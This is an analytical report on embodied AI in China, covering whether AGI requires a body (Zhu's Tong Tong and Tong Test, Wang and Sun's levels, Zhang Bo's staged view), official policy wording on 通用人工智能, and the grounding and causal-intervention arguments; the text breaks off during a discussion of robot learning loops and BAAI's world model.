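# Embodied AI in China: whether AGI needs a body, the shortage of robot data, and what both mean for AGI timelines

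## What embodied AI means and how it became part of China's AGI debate

Embodied AI (具身智能) is artificial intelligence that learns or acts through a body that interacts with its environment. Robots are the usual example, but self-driving cars and drones also count. "Physical AI", a near-synonym, means AI that perceives and acts in the physical world. Many Chinese researchers link embodied AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks. Some think no machine will reach that level without a body, while others expect AGI to arrive while robots are still clumsy. Since 2023, embodied AI has also appeared increasingly in Chinese government plans, sometimes in the same sentence as AGI.

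Part of the disagreement is about what AGI is. If "most tasks" includes nursing and plumbing, then AGI requires capable robots by definition. If it covers only work that a person can do through a computer, AGI does not have to control a robot. This report calls that digital AGI, meaning human-level ability on computer-based tasks. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, quotes two researchers, Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin, who describe embodied AI as either an essential pathway to AGI or part of its definition. This conflates two different claims. The pathway claim is about how a machine can acquire intelligence, and a sufficiently able machine without a body would refute it. No experiment could refute the definitional claim, because it is a decision about what a word means.

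### What a language model learns from, and what a robot learns from

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting text. In training, it receives a passage and assigns a probability to each word fragment that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network to make the fragment that actually followed more probable. People wrote most of this text for other purposes, so developers can copy it in bulk. Many current systems extend the method to images, sound and video.

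A robot needs a different kind of record, one that includes what the cameras showed, where the joints were, which movement came next and what happened as a result. A text may state that wet glass is slippery, but the log of a robot hand lifting a wet glass can hold the force of the grip, the moment the glass began to slide and the correction that stopped it. Hardly anyone produced such logs before roboticists wanted them. *具身智能的关键挑战和技术*, a 2026 journal article by Hao, Tang and Zheng, includes the difficulty of collecting good data among the field's main problems.

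Robot data differs from text in that it comes from contact with physical things. *具身智能发展趋势与展望* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws the contrast between static data and interaction, arguing that an embodied system keeps learning as it perceives, decides and acts, and so escapes the limits of training on a fixed collection. That distinction is real, but the two approaches overlap. Developers also train language models by having them attempt programming and mathematics problems and rewarding correct answers, which is a kind of interaction, though not a physical one. A robot that learns by copying recordings of a human operator is also learning from a fixed collection. Many robot systems even begin from a language model. *Embodied AI*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025), describes LLMs as the "linguistic and reasoning backbone" to which engineers add vision and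 action.

### Which bodies count

Embodied intelligence still has no fully settled definition, according to the trade paper China Electronics News (2025). Hannas and colleagues adopt one from Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University, who call it "an intelligent system that perceives and acts based on the physical body". Lu and Wang add that the system obtains information, understands problems, makes decisions and acts through the interaction between agent and environment, and that this generates intelligent behaviour and adaptability.

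That definition separates machines with physical bodies from those without, but it also includes a theory that the interaction produces the intelligence. A factory arm repeating a programmed weld has a body but learns nothing from using it. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer make a similar point about humanoids, many of which can do little more than sit at a reception desk and wave. They consider a human shape neither necessary nor sufficient, and instead judge a machine by whether it can decide for itself, adapt to changing surroundings and perform varied tasks.

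They also exclude software agents, programs that act only in digital environments. Xiong Youjun, who heads a state-backed robot innovation centre, excludes them too. China Electronics News quotes him as insisting on a physical body. He calls ChatGPT and DeepSeek "disembodied" (离身) intelligence, which he says only talks while embodied intelligence does the work.

Other Chinese sources use the term more broadly. Beijing's Haidian district, home to several hundred embodied AI companies, published a plan in 2024 whose definition, as Hannas and colleagues render it, covers real-time interaction with physical and virtual environments. They conclude that Chinese writers use the word for AI in both kinds of environment. Their most extreme example is a "large social simulator" in Wuhan, which the government presents as a means of realising AGI. *Aligning Cyber Space with Physical World* (Liu, Chen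 and colleagues, 2024), a wide-ranging Chinese survey, is not quite consistent on this point. Its comparison table assigns embodied AI to physical space and ChatGPT to cyberspace, but in its text AGI emerges from the control of physical bodies in both simulated and physical environments.

What the claim that AGI needs a body implies for timelines depends on what counts as a body. If the body must be physical, the claim is a strong one, because progress towards AGI must then wait for machines that move at the speed of the real world, break things and cost money to repair. If a simulated body in a simulated room is enough, the claim is easier to defend but gives much less reason to expect AGI late. Liu and colleagues describe simulators as cheap, safe and easy to scale, and a developer with enough computing power could run many simulated bodies at once without buying a robot. If any program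 that acts in some environment and learns from the result counts as having a body, then a coding agent has one too. Almost everyone could accept that version of the claim, but it no longer bears on whether AGI must wait for robots.

### From Turing to the boom of 2023

Liu and colleagues trace embodied AI to an "Embodied Turing Test" that they attribute to Alan Turing. The label came later, and the test in Turing's 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, used only typed conversation. But towards the end of the paper, Turing raised the question that now divides researchers. He wrote that a thinking machine could start with an abstract activity such as chess, or it could be given the best sense organs that money can buy and taught English as one teaches a child. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

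Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in the 1980s and early 1990s that AI needed a body. Most AI researchers then had a computer build an internal, symbolic description of the world and plan with it. Brooks instead built mobile robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each linking sensors to motors without a central plan. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that a robot could use the world itself as its model. Today's embodied AI keeps his insistence on acting in the world but drops much of the rest. Liu and colleagues give their ideal agent a "world model", a learned simulation that predicts how its surroundings will change, which is the kind of internal picture Brooks wanted to avoid.

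Chinese research on embodied AI began at about the same time. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian credits Zhang Bo, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, with pioneering it in the 1980s. Tsinghua opened its State Key Laboratory of Intelligent Technology and Systems in 1988, and Hannas and colleagues cite a Chinese account that traces the field's origins in the country to this laboratory. By 2025, Tsinghua alumni had helped found 18 embodied AI companies.

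The term "embodied AI" took off only in 2023, after ChatGPT. Models that combine language with vision gave robot builders their first ready-made component for interpreting an instruction and relating it to a scene. Embodiment first became a major theme at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2023. Andrew Yao (姚期智), a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, called "embodied AGI" the next step for large language models. China held its first national conference on embodied AI in March 2024.

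Counts of papers show the same rise, though the numbers differ greatly. Liu and colleagues found about 10,700 publications worldwide for 2023 on Google Scholar. For CSET, Hannas and colleagues searched two databases for work by scholars at Chinese institutions between January 2022 and September 2025, and found only 43 papers from Tsinghua, the most productive institution. The searches clearly measure different things, but the CSET count supports the timing of the rise, with growth from the second quarter of 2023 and a spike two years later.

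### Embodied AI and AGI in official documents

In May 2023, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote 通用人工智能, which the city's English version translates as AGI (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023). Item 11 names general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence as new paths for research. In March 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented the central government's priorities for the year in the annual Government Work Report, which mentioned embodied AI for the first time. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer note that the report listed it alongside biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G as an industry of the future.

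The most important text is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030 and dates from March 2026. Chapter 5 of the full outline, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), lists embodied AI among new sources of economic growth, next to fusion energy and brain-computer interfaces. A box on new industries adds specific tasks, including training grounds where robots practise, training that combines virtual and real environments, research on physical AI, and faster adoption of humanoids and other robots. Neither passage mentions AGI.

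The plan links embodied AI to 通用人工智能 in chapter 12, on computing power, algorithms and data. One sentence encourages innovation in multimodal AI (systems that handle images and sound as well as text), AI agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, then calls for exploring the development path of 通用人工智能. The grammar does not make the four technologies that path, and "path" could equally be "paths", since Chinese nouns do not mark the plural. Elsewhere the plan places "brain-inspired general intelligence systems" under brain science, and its box on frontier AI research covers chips, model architecture and algorithms but not embodiment. In this text, embodied AI is at most one of several candidate routes.

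The term 通用人工智能 is ambiguous. 通用 means "general-purpose" or "universal", and 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence". Together they can mean AGI, including human-level ability, or simply AI that handles many kinds of task, unlike a face-recognition system, which handles one. Translations vary. Hannas and colleagues use "General Artificial Intelligence" in their translation of the Beijing measures' title. In CSET's own translation of the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (2024), the measures' title contains "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence".

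The Beijing measures seem to use "AGI" in both senses. In item 11, the city calls for new theory and new research directions, which fits the stronger sense better. In several later items, it promises to use "AGI technologies" to answer questions from the public, guide hospital patients and control financial risk. No machine had human-level ability across most tasks in 2023, so in those items the phrase must mean something like large models.

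It is similarly unclear whether national leaders mean AGI when they use the term 通用人工智能, which can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior decision-making body, stressed the development of 通用人工智能. The newsletter ChinaTalk recounts that an article in the party's *People's Daily* later explained the phrase by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialised AI. That distinction concerns breadth of use and does not refer to surpassing human intelligence. Analysts who translate the term differently disagree about when AGI entered national policy. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the new plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, while the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s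 AI Strategy* finds AGI already in the State Council's 2017 AI plan.

Qian offers the best argument for reading the 2026 wording as AGI. The sentence after the one on 通用人工智能 deals with "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型), so the drafters had a separate term for existing systems and treated them as a separate track. State media also support this reading. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" in its English report on the draft. Qian's argument shows that the drafters meant something beyond today's large models, but not how far beyond, because the sentence on 通用人工智能 sets no level of ability. The Beijing measures are also a reason not to rely on official English wording. "AGI, in a loose sense" is probably the fairest reading.

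Even on that reading, official support for embodied AI is weak evidence that officials think AGI needs a body, because they have other reasons to want robots. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer list economic growth, an ageing population, military strength and influence abroad before AGI, and they attribute the AGI goal to a government research institute and to scholars such as Zhang Bo. In *Embodied AI*, a report from the Berlin institute MERICS, Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026) write "possibly" before AGI when they list the benefits that policymakers see.

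### Three questions and three positions

Discussions of embodied AI tend to merge three questions: whether AGI needs a body, what limits robots, and when each milestone will come. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others. A shortage of robot data delays AGI only if AGI needs robots; otherwise it delays only robots. A humanoid that could tidy any kitchen would not show whether a machine without a body could have matched human thought sooner. Forecasts can be ambiguous too, since "AGI by 2030" may refer to digital AGI or to a system that can also do physical work such as plumbing.

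Chinese researchers hold three main positions on whether AGI needs a body. Some think a machine must learn through a body from the start. Lu and Wang lean this way, describing large models' lack of physical interaction as a bottleneck on the path to AGI. Others, including Zhang Bo and Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen, see embodiment as the last step, after language models and software agents. The third position is that AGI need not wait for robots. The AI company DeepSeek acts as if this were true. Its stated goal is AGI, and according to Qian, it has bet on mathematics and code, multimodality, and natural language, with no clear interest in embodiment.

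## The view that general intelligence must be learned through a body

Some Chinese researchers think a machine must learn through a body from the start, and Song-Chun Zhu (朱松纯) has described in the most detail what that would involve. Zhu, a computer vision researcher who taught for many years at American universities, directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which he founded in 2020 with government backing. He calls current AI a "parrot paradigm" and wants to replace it with a "crow paradigm", in which an agent reasons from its own values and from cause and effect.

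His view combines the definitional claim, that an agent unable to act physically is not generally intelligent, with a causal one, that a machine can learn some of the abilities that make up general intelligence only by acting and seeing the result. Someone could accept either claim without the other. A roboticist might say that an AGI must be able to do plumbing, and still expect a machine to learn it mostly from video. A psychologist might test for AGI only through conversation, but doubt that a machine could pass without first learning through a body, as a child does.

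### Zhu's artificial child

BIGAI's main demonstration is Tong Tong, a simulated child that it presented in January 2024. Zhu described Tong Tong's upbringing in a television interview, reported in the Geopolitechs newsletter post *What is AGI*. Her world began as a desktop with toys, which she learned to pick up, move and stack. Zhu's team then gave her a room to walk and dance in, and later a three-bedroom apartment with a washing machine, parents, grandparents and eventually a younger brother. A kindergarten came next, then a town where she has to go back and forth between people to solve a larger problem.

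Zhu calls Tong Tong "really the first AGI agent". BIGAI first compared her to a child of three or four, and later in 2024 compared an updated version to a child of five or six. Outsiders have done little to check either comparison. Zhu seems to use "AGI" to mean a kind of agent, one that grows by taking on a widening range of tasks, rather than a level of ability. This usage is coherent, but it makes his claim much weaker than it sounds.

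Tong Tong has only a virtual body, like a video game character, so the researcher most closely associated with embodied AGI in China has built his main example without a robot.

### What the Tong Test measures

In the same interview, Zhu calls AGI "a big mathematical space". *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-wrote, explains what such a space might be. ("Tong" is the first syllable of the Chinese for "general".) It begins with the weaknesses of existing tests. Turing's imitation game uses only language, gives a pass or a fail rather than a score, and depends on how much the judge knows. Collections of fixed tasks, such as labelling images, reward a system for solving those particular problems.

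They would instead test a machine through what they call dynamic embodied physical and social interactions, in an environment where objects obey physical laws and other agents have beliefs and wishes. Their recurring example is a household machine, which may come across a crying baby, a hundred-dollar bill near spilled coffee, or a small child who wants sharp scissors. Nobody will have given it an instruction for each case.

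In their notation, a task is a pair T = (φ_initial, φ_target). Each φ is a set of states of the environment that count as equivalent:

φ = {s | fᵢ(s) = tᵢ, i = 1, …, k}

Here, s is a complete state, each function fᵢ picks out one feature of it, such as the distance between two objects, and tᵢ is the value that feature must have. For the task of filling a cup, φ_initial contains every state in which the cup is empty and φ_target every state in which it is full, regardless of what else is happening in the room. States also have a social part, which represents agents' beliefs as probabilities. For example, telling someone where her keys are changes the social part of the state but doesn't move the keys.

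Software can keep generating new tasks by varying and combining these features. Peng and colleagues consider this essential. They argue that if N tasks are not enough to make a system general, N + 1 are not enough either, so generality must mean coping with an unlimited number of tasks that nobody defined in advance. The same reasoning would imply that adding grains of sand one at a time never makes a heap. The argument does show that counting tasks is a poor measure of generality, but any practical test still has to use a finite sample, as they accept. The notation also isn't specific to kitchens. If s is the state of a computer's files, "repair this program" is a task of the same form, and there is no limit to the number of programs either.

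The test scores five abilities: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. Each has five levels of rising difficulty, based on infant milestones, expert judgment and a review of how AI has developed. A sixth score, for values, also has five levels, ranging from physiological and survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group. The hardest tasks an agent completes determine its level on each scale. Cleaning a table, for example, might require level 2 vision, level 3 motor skills and reasoning, and level 2 values. Each agent gets six separate scores, so excellent language cannot hide poor motor skills. To measure values, the examiner gives the agent no goal. For example, the examiner watches whether the agent moves a cup that is dangerously close to the edge of a table.

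Peng and colleagues include embodiment for a largely practical reason. AGI is supposed to serve human society, so it must be able to take part in daily life and industry. They call embodied AI only "a promising technology path" to AGI. They accept virtual bodies as well as physical ones, and chose a virtual platform partly to control costs. The platform has an adapter that supplies abilities a model lacks, so a model with no motor control could take the test using movements from the adapter, and it is unclear what its motor score would then mean.

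*Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the path to AGI into phases. In the general phase, an agent in a simulated home must manage tasks that five- and six-year-olds can do, such as organising a suitcase, tidying a desk and solving puzzles. People can attempt the same tasks in virtual reality, which allows a direct comparison. In the specialised phase, the agent masters fields such as Go or mathematics. The agent has a simulated body from the start but gets a physical one, such as a robot or a car, only in the applicable phase, when it works in the real world. General and specialised skills can reinforce each other, but the paper proposes that an agent reach a threshold of general competence before it specialises. Current language models have developed specialised skills first, and the four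 older ones in the paper's trial struggled most with physical tasks.

Beijing now has an official test with a similar setting. The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *Specification of Visual Cognitive Ability Test of Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a local standard in force since 1 September 2026, covers AGI's visual abilities in the home. The Chinese term translated as "artificial general intelligence", 通用人工智能, may mean only "general-purpose AI" here, as in other Beijing documents.

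### Two scales for robots that end in AGI

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, examine how far robots are from being both human-like and general, and set aside the question of whether AGI needs a body. They define "embodied AGI" as embodied AI that interacts as people do and matches them at diverse, open-ended tasks in the real world. They borrow the idea of five levels from self-driving cars.

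| Level | What the robot can do | Comparison with driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | One well-defined task, such as grasping, even in somewhat unfamiliar conditions | Speed control |
| L2 | Splits an instruction into simpler actions from a fixed set of skills, such as grasping and then cutting | Parking |
| L3 | Many kinds of task, with adjustments as conditions change, but unreliable on entirely new ones | Long motorway trips while a person monitors |
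| L4 | A broad range of tasks it has never met, with the help of an internal model of physical laws | Most driving, with little human intervention |
| L5 | A wide range of everyday human needs, with human-like self-awareness and social understanding | All driving, with no human intervention |

Wang and Sun place a robot on the scale according to the range of its senses and outputs, how human-like its cognition is, how fast it responds and how well it generalises. They put the field in 2025 between L1 and L2. L5, the top level, requires much more than physical skill. A robot that could nurse, cook and mend a roof would still fall short of it without a sense of its own identity.

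People could easily misread the scheme as supporting the claim that AGI by definition needs a body. Wang and Sun describe embodied AGI as the intersection of AGI and embodied AI, which leaves room for AGI without a body. They also compare L5 with a "still-emerging stage of textual AGI".

China's grading guide for embodied intelligence, issued by the National Library of Standards in October 2024, comes closer to the definitional claim. According to Hannas and colleagues, it grades progress in perception, cognition, decision-making, autonomy and generalisation, and its final grade, G5, is AGI. This treats AGI as the most advanced form of embodied intelligence. A program that did every computer-based job as well as people do would have no place on the scale. But the guide grades only embodied systems, so it cannot rule out AGI in other systems.

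The guide also appears to have had limited official weight. Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026) describes a testing framework from April 2026 as China's first industry standard for embodied AI, so the 2024 guide must have had a different status. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, drafted the standard with more than 40 other organisations. The standard took effect on 1 June 2026 and covers benchmark tests, system frameworks and capability requirements.

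### What a definition can settle

No definition of AGI can show that digital systems will stall. If everyone reserved the term for machines at G5, a model that could prove theorems, run companies and design drugs would no longer count as AGI, but its abilities would be the same.

The claim that general intelligence by definition includes physical skill is also hard to apply to people. A person with advanced motor neurone disease may be able to move only her eyes, but nobody concludes that she has lost her general intelligence. Some people who are deaf and blind have mastered several languages. If general intelligence doesn't require physical skill in people, defenders of the claim need to explain why it should in machines.

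Proponents can reply that these people still have bodies. They feel hunger and pain, many of them moved freely before they fell ill, and even someone with severe limits from birth has acted on the world by crying or turning her eyes. This is a fair reply, but it abandons the definitional claim for the causal one, that the body matters because of what it taught the person rather than what she can now do with it.

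The definitional claim does give anyone who forecasts AGI good reason to say whether physical tasks count. The Tong Test is useful here because it reports motor skills separately instead of including them in a general verdict.

### From "important path" to "only way"

CFCS, a computing research centre at Peking University, wrote in a workshop notice that a body lets an agent interact with things and choose what to perceive, and that supporters of embodiment conjecture that these abilities are the key to general intelligence. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) are more certain, concluding in *Embodied Intelligence* that learning through real-world interaction is essential for getting from narrow AI to AGI.

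Lu Cewu and Wang He see large models' lack of physical interaction as a bottleneck. They say research is shifting from "Internet AI", which learns from large static datasets, to embodied AI. In 2025, Tan Tieniu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, went further and called embodied intelligence "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence", in Hannas and colleagues' translation.

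A bottleneck slows progress but may have a way around it, whereas Tan's "only way" allows no alternative. His remark, though, is about the development of AI in general and does not mention AGI. He may have meant that systems trained on human records will eventually exhaust them, while an agent that acts can keep producing new experience. Hannas and colleagues list this among the theoretical advantages of embodiment, since the universe is the only limit on such data. But a program that writes and runs code also produces new experience, so "only" would be too strong even if he meant that.

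Some Chinese texts make a milder claim. The Beijing municipal government's *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, an action plan for the city's embodied AI industry, calls embodied intelligence an "important" technical path to AGI. Zheng and colleagues describe it as one of the key paths towards machines that think and act like people. Neither wording implies that AI without a body must fail. To show that embodiment is the only path, supporters need to argue that some necessary ability can't be acquired without a body.

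### Words and the things they refer to

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), compared a machine that manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters, and the search never reaches anything outside the dictionary. Applied to language models, the argument runs:

1. A language model learns what words mean only from their relations to other words.
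2. To understand a word such as "heavy", a system must connect it to heavy things.
3. Only an agent that senses and acts in the world can make that connection.
4. General intelligence requires this kind of understanding.

Therefore, a language model without a body cannot become generally intelligent.

Max Riesenhuber, a Georgetown neuroscientist whom Hannas and colleagues quote, thinks models without grounding are prone to misinterpreting things and to "hallucinating", or confidently inventing falsehoods. Peng and colleagues add in the 2024 paper that fluent language captures only one aspect of thought and may miss much of emotion, memory and perception.

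But leading models no longer learn only from words, and a model with a camera can learn to connect the word "red" to red things without having an arm. Blind people also give reason to doubt how much direct experience understanding requires. Someone blind from birth can learn from conversation that blood is red, and can use colour words sensibly. This shows that language can teach people about things they have not perceived, although it does not show that a mind could do without all the senses, because blind people have others.

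The argument is much stronger for touch and force, which video does not record and few people could describe precisely enough for a machine to copy. A system trained only on text and video probably lacks some of this knowledge and would need physical sensors to acquire it. This is a good reason to expect it to be clumsy in a kitchen, but not to fail at law or algebra.

### Learning causes by intervening

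Watching two things happen together often does not reveal which causes the other. For any two variables X and Y, the probability of seeing both can be written in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

A table of how often X and Y occur together can't show whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or a hidden common cause produces both. Intervening on one of them can help tell these explanations apart. A barometer's needle falls before storms, so P(storm | needle low) is high. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, the chance of a storm stays the same. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as P(storm | do(needle low)) = P(storm), where "do" marks a change that someone imposes on the system.

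This gives supporters of embodiment a stronger argument:

1. General intelligence requires knowledge of cause and effect.
2. Passive observation often fits several causal explanations equally well.
3. An agent that changes something and watches the result can rule some of them out.
4. Only an agent with a body can do this.

Therefore, general intelligence requires a body.

Causality is also central to Zhu's account of behaviour. In an example from the Tong Test paper, a hungry monkey wants bananas that hang two metres up. It cannot jump that high, so it climbs the tree. Hunger supplies the goal, and physical law determines which actions will achieve it. On learning, Jiang and colleagues cite the psychologist Linda Smith's 2005 "embodiment hypothesis" that thinking develops through interaction with the physical environment. Infants, for example, learn about physical laws by touching and handling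 objects. Peng and colleagues cite research that compared language models with children and found the models especially weak at causal reasoning, which they say "may require embodied and self-initiated explorations".

The "may" is appropriate because studies of infants cannot show that every learner must acquire causal knowledge the way infants do. The premise that only an agent with a body can intervene is false unless "body" includes software. A coding agent can change one line of a program, run it again and see whether the error disappears. An agent in a simulator can remove one block from a tower and see what falls. Tong Tong also learns in a simulation, so Zhu's own project relies on intervention that isn't physical.

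A learner also does not have to carry out every intervention itself. Much of the scientific record describes what happened when somebody else changed something. A drug trial report, for example, gives the outcomes for patients who received the drug and for those who received a placebo, and a reader can learn from it without running the trial.

Simulations are seriously limited because they contain only the causes that their builders put in. An agent that practises in a simulated kitchen learns how the simulator treats friction and spilled milk, but real milk may behave differently. Someone has to test the simulation against the world to find such errors. A human technician or an automated laboratory could do this, even if the system that designed the experiment has no body. The intervention argument is therefore a good case against relying entirely on passive observation, and it shows that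 new physical knowledge ultimately depends on physical experiments. It does not show that the AI must perform them itself, or that it must start by doing so.

### Values and other people

The Tong Test paper also supports an argument for embodiment based on values. No list of instructions can cover every situation, so a general agent must sometimes set its own tasks, and it needs values to choose among them. If it can learn human values, and what people believe and want, only by living among people, then it needs a body to take part in their lives. Zhu's decision to give Tong Tong a family fits this reasoning. Wang and Sun similarly want robots to develop their understanding of themselves and their relationships over a lifetime, whereas most current language models get theirs from a fixed text prompt.

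Peng and colleagues themselves describe ways to give a machine values without an upbringing. Designers can specify some in advance, such as a high value on human safety, and adjust others through human feedback or by training on people's preferences. Much of human social life also takes place in words, and a machine could learn a great deal about people from the letters in which they quarrel, apologise, negotiate and fall in love. Hannas and colleagues say only that interaction with humans "facilitates" the learning of emotional and social intelligence, which is easier to defend than the claim that it is necessary.

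Supporters could instead argue that values depend on needs. People care about food and safety because they can starve and bleed, whereas a program has nothing at stake. This would explain why the Tong Test puts survival needs lowest on its scale of values. But the argument would give little reason to prefer a robot to a simulation, because a robot's low battery is no more obviously hunger than a number labelled "hunger" in a simulated child.

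There is also a difference between knowing what people value and caring about it. A machine might correctly predict that a parent would not want a toddler to have scissors, and hand them over anyway. Such a machine would be dangerous, but it could still be intelligent. The argument from values is more persuasive as advice about testing, because watching what an agent does when nobody has given it a goal can reveal priorities that exam questions would not. A household robot would also need to spend time in its particular household to learn that household's habits.

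### Why start with the body?

AGI may not need a body at the start, even if it eventually needs one. Hannas and colleagues cite a 2023 article in which Anthony Zador and co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, give a reason to start with the body. They argue that most of the work of building general AI lies in matching the perceptual and motor abilities of animals, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence is considerably smaller. Evolution followed this order, with animals that could see and move long before any that could talk. But engineers have not had to follow it, and computers were beating chess champions while robots still struggled to walk. If perception and movement are the larger part of the work, that is a reason to expect capable robots to arrive late, but it doesn't mean abstract reasoning has to wait for them.

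In *The Grail Quest*, the Chinese philosophers Xue and Liu question the idea of embodied AGI itself, writing of an "embodied-general paradox" and counting "embodied generality" among the field's obsessions. They propose a more modest goal, AI that acts autonomously with a local model of its world and is general only within its own ecological setting. Their proposal suggests why embodiment and generality might conflict. If an agent's body and surroundings shape its intelligence, that intelligence should suit them, and it is not obvious why it would work elsewhere. A defender of embodied AGI could answer that humans also have particular bodies, yet can reason about atoms and distant galaxies. But humans do so largely with language, mathematics and instruments, and a machine can learn at least language and mathematics without a body.

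## The view that a body is the last step on the way to AGI

Zhang Bo, Zhou Bowen and several other Chinese researchers and company founders see a body as the last step toward AGI. They expect large models to learn from text and images first, then to act in software, and only later to learn from the physical world, whereas Zhu's simulated child, Tong Tong, has a body from the start. Progress so far fits the order they expect, since language models could pass professional exams when robots still could not reliably fold laundry. Xue and Liu, who are critical of the idea, say people across universities and industry hope that embodied agents will complete AGI's "last mile".

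But "last" can mean either that a machine is not an AGI until it has learned through a body, or that AI reaches AGI first and then moves into the physical world. Estimated dates for AGI can differ by many years depending on which meaning is used.

### Language first, then software, then the physical world

According to Qian's summary, the Tsinghua computer scientist Zhang Bo sees three steps to AGI. First, language models interact with people, then AI agents interact with the virtual world, and finally embodied AI interacts with the physical world.

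The source of correction changes at each stage. If a chatbot gives a bad recipe, its developers find out only when a person complains. If an agent fills in a booking form wrongly, the website returns an error message. If a robot overfills a cup, the spill shows the mistake. A fluent answer can fool a person, but it can't change a physical result. Physical corrections are also slower and more expensive to collect, which is a practical reason to leave them until last.

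Zhang Bo considers the last stage necessary. He thinks most AI research has wrongly treated thinking as separable from the body and its surroundings. In an article that Hannas and colleagues quote, he writes that intelligent behaviour depends on interaction with the physical environment as well as on the brain. This seems to conflict with his three stages, because the first two can go ahead without a body. He could reply that those two stages produce useful pieces of intelligence, which become general only when physical experience connects them. He would then agree with Zhu that AGI needs a body, and disagree only about when to introduce it.

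Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, puts embodied interaction at the last stage of AGI development, when AI can use its physical presence to actively learn from the world and simulate it. In 2024, he described the route to AGI as 通专融合, the fusion of generalist and expert abilities.

According to Qian, Andrew Yao expects large models to remain the core foundation for everything that follows, including embodied AI. He also considers embodied AI crucial for machines to understand the physical world. These views are consistent if the model provides language and reasoning while the body provides experience of objects and forces. Pu Muming, a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences whom Hannas and colleagues quote, similarly says a language model can be a robot's brain but can't truly interact with its environment while it is only software.

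These accounts make a good case that robots need large models. Zheng and colleagues agree, and call generative AI a key technology for speeding up embodied intelligence. Whether large models need robots is a separate question. Hannas and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the Chinese approach, acknowledge that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI. They find it hard to tell how much of the research will speed up AGI and how much will only produce better robots.

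Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, distinguishes information intelligence, which is digital, from physical and biological intelligence. In his essay *人工智能发展的一些观点* (2024), physical intelligence means applying large models to driverless cars, robots, drones, factories and power grids. Biological intelligence means connecting large models to human brains and other living things. He expects the three to merge eventually.

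The essay gives only weak support for a strict sequence, although Qian's description of the biological layer as lying beyond the physical one suggests an order. It lists five directions for large models and puts "edge intelligence", which means running models on phones and televisions, between software agents and physical intelligence. AI presumably doesn't need edge intelligence before it can drive. Zhang does think the physical side is behind, and said in June 2026 that its ChatGPT-style breakthrough was about five years away (Ge, 2026, *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*). He also doubts that today's language models truly understand the physical world, and wants researchers to combine them with first principles and explicit knowledge. If he is right, attaching a body to a current model would not be enough to reach AGI.

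### How the learning loop works

Zhang Peng is chief executive of Zhipu, also called Z.ai, which develops the GLM language models. In an interview shortly before the company's stock market listing, he explained how physical interaction could improve a model. "First, you build a brain," he said, and then you give it hands and feet. The model gets feedback from its actions, which it uses to learn and change itself, he said.

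Suppose a robot has to fetch a spoon from a drawer that sticks. The loop would run roughly as follows:

1. A multimodal model interprets the camera images and the instruction. It identifies the drawer, the handle and the goal.
2. A world model predicts what each possible action would do. If s is the present state of the kitchen and a is an action, it computes a predicted next state, ŝ′ = f(s, a). It predicts that a gentle pull will open the drawer.
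3. The robot takes the action with the best predicted result, and pulls gently.
4. Its sensors record the actual next state, s′, in which the drawer is still shut.
5. Training adjusts the model in light of the result. Next time, it predicts that this drawer needs a harder pull.

The fourth step produces two kinds of feedback. The gap between ŝ′ and s′ measures how wrong the prediction was, and the missing spoon shows that the attempt failed. The robot can use the first kind to improve its world model even when it fails at the task. Zhang Peng speaks of a "reinforcement signal", which usually means the second kind, a score for success or failure.

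Developers have made the most progress on the first step. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, has trained a model that handles text, images and video in the same way, by predicting the next item in a sequence. Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* describes the work, which appeared in *Nature*.

The second step is less advanced. At an event in June 2026, BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, called the lack of a general world model the core bottleneck for embodied AI, China Securities Journal reported. BAAI released an early version of such a model, Physis-v0.1, at the event, along with a robot "brain" designed around predicting physical states.

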